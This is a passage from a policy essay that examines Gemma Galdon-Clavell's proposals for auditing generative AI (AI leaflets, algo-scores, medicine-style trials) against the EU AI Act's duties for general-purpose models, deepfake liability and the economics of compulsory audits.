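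| Paid access through the maker's service | Make the same comparison, less cleanly | Whether the maker's hidden filters or instructions affected the results |
| None | Test the finished chatbot and read any model card the maker has published | Whether a fault comes from the model or from what the company added |

Career Scoops is the best case because anyone can download Llama, so an auditor can test the bare model as well as the finished chatbot. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bare model recommends engineering to 40 per cent of boys and 20 per cent of girls with the same interests, and the chatbot recommends it to 32 and 28 per cent. The company's system prompt and documents would then have cut the gap from 20 points to 4. If the gap had grown instead, the auditor could look there for the cause. The auditor could also search the occupational data for the source of the "essential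 trait" language.

Eticas lists both the fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a model) and the RAG documents as unavailable when an auditor has only paid access to the model. This seems too pessimistic about the documents, because a company that builds a chatbot on a rented model usually chooses them itself and can show them to its auditor.

Researchers are also working on ways to find out what data a model was trained on. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) offers tests of whether that data included a particular document or collection, with a controlled rate of false alarms. Its case studies include medical questions and answers that developers might have used for fine-tuning. Such tests usually rely on the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which are easy to get if the model's weights are open but often hard to get through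 a paid service.

An auditor with no inside access can still compare a chatbot with its competitors. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to do this by measuring how far a model's answers on a chosen subject differ from those of similar models. The researchers found that companies' own policies can noticeably change a deployed model's behaviour, whatever the underlying model. The auditor has to first suspect a problem in a particular area, and the result depends on which models are used for comparison. If all of those models steer girls away from engineering, a chatbot that does the same will look normal.

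## What she wants the law to require of the makers of generative AI

Most companies can put a chatbot on the market without an outside audit, and Galdon-Clavell wants the law to change that. She gave her reasons in an interview for International Women's Day, published on 8 March 2026 in Fundació Catalunya Europa's *8M*.

### Control before and after release

Galdon-Clavell wants the law to require checks on generative AI both before it reaches the public (ex ante control) and once it is in use (ex post control). She thinks the GDPR relied on ex ante control and produced "legal-compliance theatre", in which lawyers write impact assessments, companies appoint people to the required posts, and nobody controls what happens when the system reaches the population.

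This is a little unfair to the GDPR, which also gives authorities powers over systems in use. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. She was more accurate in 2022, when she told Renaissance Numérique that Europe already had strict oversight on paper but nobody was implementing it.

She would treat AI like a new medicine, with checks during development, trials before it goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring matters because a trial can easily miss a rare harm that will affect many people once the system is widely used.

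Her other argument for monitoring is that companies have no reason to measure slow effects, such as the exclusion of women or the erosion of democracy. They look for obvious errors, such as an algorithm that refuses women credit, because these hurt their business. Her argument seems right for a careers chatbot that steers girls towards lower-paid work, since the school that bought it may never notice. But such effects are hard to trace to one cause. If fewer girls apply to study engineering, the chatbot, their teachers and the job market may all have contributed, so a legal duty to measure the chatbot's effect would be of little use without a comparison group of pupils who didn't use it.

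Galdon-Clavell gives the history behind the medical comparison in her leaflet proposal for the EDPB. A 1902 advertisement praised heroin as a thoroughly tested cough remedy. In 1938, the United States began to require proof that medicines were safe before they were sold, after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people. Its regulator later refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer had not supplied basic data. In Europe, where the drug was on sale, many babies died and thousands were born with severe health problems.

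The history is a good reason not to rely on a seller's claims, but it doesn't show that a language model can be tested like a drug. A drug trial starts with an illness, a dose and an outcome to measure, and nobody can choose those for a model with no fixed use. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, made a similar objection to the draft AI Act, which assumed, as EU product law traditionally does, that a product has a single, well-defined purpose.

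The best reply is to test each use separately. Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, and they could likewise require a benefits chatbot to be tried with real enquiries before an office relies on it. Tests of the underlying model could then concentrate on faults that every use inherits, much as Mökander and colleagues suggest. Updates would still be a problem, because a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. Galdon-Clavell's proposal calls for a new leaflet after any "major system change" but doesn't define what counts as one.

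### AI leaflets and algo-scores

She submitted her two proposals for standard public information in January 2023 and updated them in June 2024, so some of the passages on generative AI may date from the update. The first, the AI leaflet, is a short summary of a system's properties, modelled on the leaflet in a medicine box. It has six groups of fields:

- General information covers the version, the owner and suppliers, the risk level under the AI Act and any existing documents, such as an earlier audit.
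- The process section sets out the system's purpose, the uses it was not designed for, and how people handle its results.
- For the training data, the leaflet lists sources, dates, legal basis and privacy measures.
- The model section names the method, the variables that count and the quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise or minimise.
- Under bias and impacts, developers give error rates and results for each protected group, before and after each technical fix. They must justify any gap between a group's share of good outcomes and its share of the population.
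- Redress covers how people can appeal, how many did and how often they won.

The technical team fills in the leaflet and publishes it when the system is released. Galdon-Clavell chose the technical team because, in her experience, legal teams often write impact assessments without the access or skills to judge the technology. She hopes the leaflet will also protect small companies from "inherited liability", meaning legal responsibility for the harm done by a faulty AI product they bought.

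She says in one place that the leaflet should be accessible to the general public and in another that it is for a "tech-savvy audience". Her second proposal, the algo-score, is meant to bridge that gap. It is a letter label, like the one on a fridge, that covers three levels: governance, the model's fairness and performance, and monitoring after release. Developers can add up to three plus signs to any letter by doing more than they must, for example by having an independent auditor verify their information.

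A fridge's energy label is based on the electricity it uses, but AI has no agreed unit like the watt. In her algo-score document for the EDPB, Galdon-Clavell therefore proposes grading developers on whether they have completed certain exercises and documents. A company could improve its letter grade by producing more paperwork, which is very close to what she dislikes about the GDPR. The leaflet is better in this respect because it is meant to include results by group. Eticas's 2026 draft is clearly better than both because it bases its grades largely on test results.

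The proposals would also require less than she called for in 2022, when she told Renaissance Numérique that any AI system entering the market should go through an audit with public results. Under the algo-score, regular bias audits count towards the letter grade, but independent verification only earns a plus.

### The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use. The law firm CMS writes that this no longer seemed enough after the success of generative AI, and that rules for "foundation models" entered the draft of 14 June 2023. That November, Spain, which was chairing the talks between governments, proposed letting the Commission demand access to such models. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the plan included adversarial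 evaluations of "high-impact" models, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Galdon-Clavell does not appear to have commented publicly on these rules, during the negotiations or since. Her known criticism is of the earlier draft, whose risk levels she thought would label many risky systems as low-risk. The comparison between her demands and the final rules is therefore inferred from her general proposals.

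The final Act requires every maker of a general-purpose AI model, its term for a model that can serve many purposes, to do four things:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

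Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

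The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable internal values. Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the careers chatbot that Eticas audited, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the line. The Commission can also designate smaller models, although the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls its criteria "quite vague".

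These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine makers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market when the rules took effect, including Llama 3.3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign. The code includes a standard documentation form, the nearest official equivalent to an AI leaflet. The form is for the authorities and, in part, for companies that build on the model. The code encourages makers to consider publishing the form but doesn't require it.

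Parliament and the member states then amended the Act in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose models, but it affects Galdon-Clavell's main field, because software that sorts job applicants or decides on benefits is high-risk.

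### Where the Act meets her demands

| Her demand | All general-purpose models | Extra duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard public information | Public summary of training content only | None in the Act |
| Trials before release | Record of tests and their results | Evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| Monitoring in use | None | Reports of serious incidents |
| Measurement of slow social harms | None | Assessment of risks to rights and society, if they count as systemic |
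| Independent audit with public results | None | None in the Act; outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

The Act comes closest to the medicine model for the most powerful models, whose makers have duties both before and after release. It mainly requires documents from the makers of other models. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements for model developers and classes 27 of them as disclosures. Only one involves disclosure to the public.

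The information that makers must give to companies building on their models would still help a buyer complete some of the leaflet's fields. But a school couldn't learn from it whether its careers chatbot gives girls a narrower range of options. The maker of a model below the threshold has no systemic-risk duties, and a chatbot that only gives advice, without admitting or grading pupils, is unlikely to count as high-risk. This illustrates the problem she saw in the risk levels.

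The Act and the code address her worry about democratic erosion better, at least on paper. The Act's preamble mentions harm to democratic processes as a possible systemic risk, and the code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Discrimination against women is not one of the four, although makers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

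The Act doesn't require regular independent audits of any general-purpose model. The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it doesn't have to. Signatories of the code agree to outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Even makers of most high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. Hartmann (2024) sees a regulatory gap here and calls for third-party audits, with access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

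EU law already goes further in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

### Responsibility for deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. According to Fundació Catalunya Europa, 99 per cent of pornographic deepfake content shows women. Asked about tools that make pornographic or defamatory fakes, Galdon-Clavell said that "full responsibility should lie with the companies that create them". She wants companies to look for harmful uses and cut off the people responsible, for instance by identifying an account or an internet address. She accepts that some misuse will still happen, because preventing all of it would require "an unacceptable system of surveillance and population control".

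Her position could mean strict liability, under which a company pays whenever someone makes an illegal fake with its tool, however good its safeguards are. It could also mean a duty of care, under which the company pays only if its safeguards were inadequate. "Full responsibility" sounds like strict liability, but she also says that developers must do everything within their power to prevent illegal uses, which is closer to a duty of care, the easier reading to defend.

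Strict liability could restrict lawful speech. Suppose an image generator receives a million requests, 1,000 of them abusive, and its filter blocks 95 per cent of the abusive requests and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. The filter would stop 950 abusive requests and 9,990 lawful ones, and let 50 abusive requests through. A company that must pay for those 50, and loses little by refusing the 9,990, will probably make its filter stricter, which would block more lawful requests from people such as satirists and sex educators. More than nine in ten blocked requests in this example are lawful, so a company should also check a blocked request before it suspends the user's account.

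Simona Levi, a digital rights activist whom the foundation interviewed for the same page, was warier of new restrictions. She said that people who suffer verbal abuse in the street don't ask for the street to be closed, and that sexism online doesn't justify limiting digital rights. Her comparison works better for insults than for a tool that undresses people in photographs, because banning the tool would leave the rest of the internet open.

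Downloadable models are a harder problem, because a company can suspend an account on its own website but can't stop someone who runs a copy of the model at home. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* warned during the negotiations that the Act could stifle open models, which let small developers build their own systems. The company makes the downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion, so it has an interest in the outcome, but full liability for every copy would be a strong reason not to release a model.

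A fairer rule would hold each company responsible for what it can control. The maker of an open model can remove abusive images from the training data and test the model before release, while the company that turns it into an app can filter requests and suspend users. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) similarly divides duties among makers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Galdon-Clavell's phrase "the companies that create them" doesn't distinguish between these roles.

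EU law only partly helps victims get compensation. *La cadena de valor ética y jurídica de la IA* discusses the Commission's decision to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. New product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, but a privacy violation alone is not enough for a claim.

The EU has banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). It supports Galdon-Clavell's view that the law should deal with the companies behind harmful tools as well as their users. A ban also suits this harm better than monitoring, which comes too late for a woman whose colleagues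 have already seen the picture. The Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content would not help her much either.

But an app sold for undressing people is an easy case, because its maker can hardly claim not to know how customers will use it. General-purpose tools will test her view better. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, answers questions and writes code, but in January 2026 users were also getting it to produce sexualised images of real women. If authorities act against such tools when their safeguards are poor, and leave careful makers alone, they will be applying something like her duty of care. The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet say how authorities will use it.

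### Her interest in compulsory audits

Compulsory audits would bring more customers to Galdon-Clavell's company, Eticas. Mozilla describes Eticas's software platform, ITACA, as the first to automate the analysis and monitoring of an AI system's impact, and Ashoka's *Make Algorithmic Audits As Ubiquitous As Seatbelts* credits Eticas with developing "a new market". The details of her proposals would also help auditors, since the leaflet has a field for an audit score and a developer can earn a plus by paying for independent verification.

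This is a reason to examine her proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong. Others have reached similar conclusions without an auditing business to promote. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (October 2023) called for vetted researchers to have access to AI models so that they can test them for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also called for legal protection for good-faith auditors. Researchers' access would give the public some of the benefits of an audit without creating a captive market for companies like Eticas.

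If audits become compulsory, the rules for auditors will matter a lot. Farley and Lansang (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argue for government-mandated audits by professional auditors and draw on the example of financial auditing. EU law makes large listed companies change their financial auditors periodically and bars those auditors from selling them many other services. A regulator could go further and choose the AI auditor itself, so that a company can't pick a lenient one. Galdon-Clavell's method would need to change under such rules, because her auditors propose fixes and then report on whether those fixes worked.
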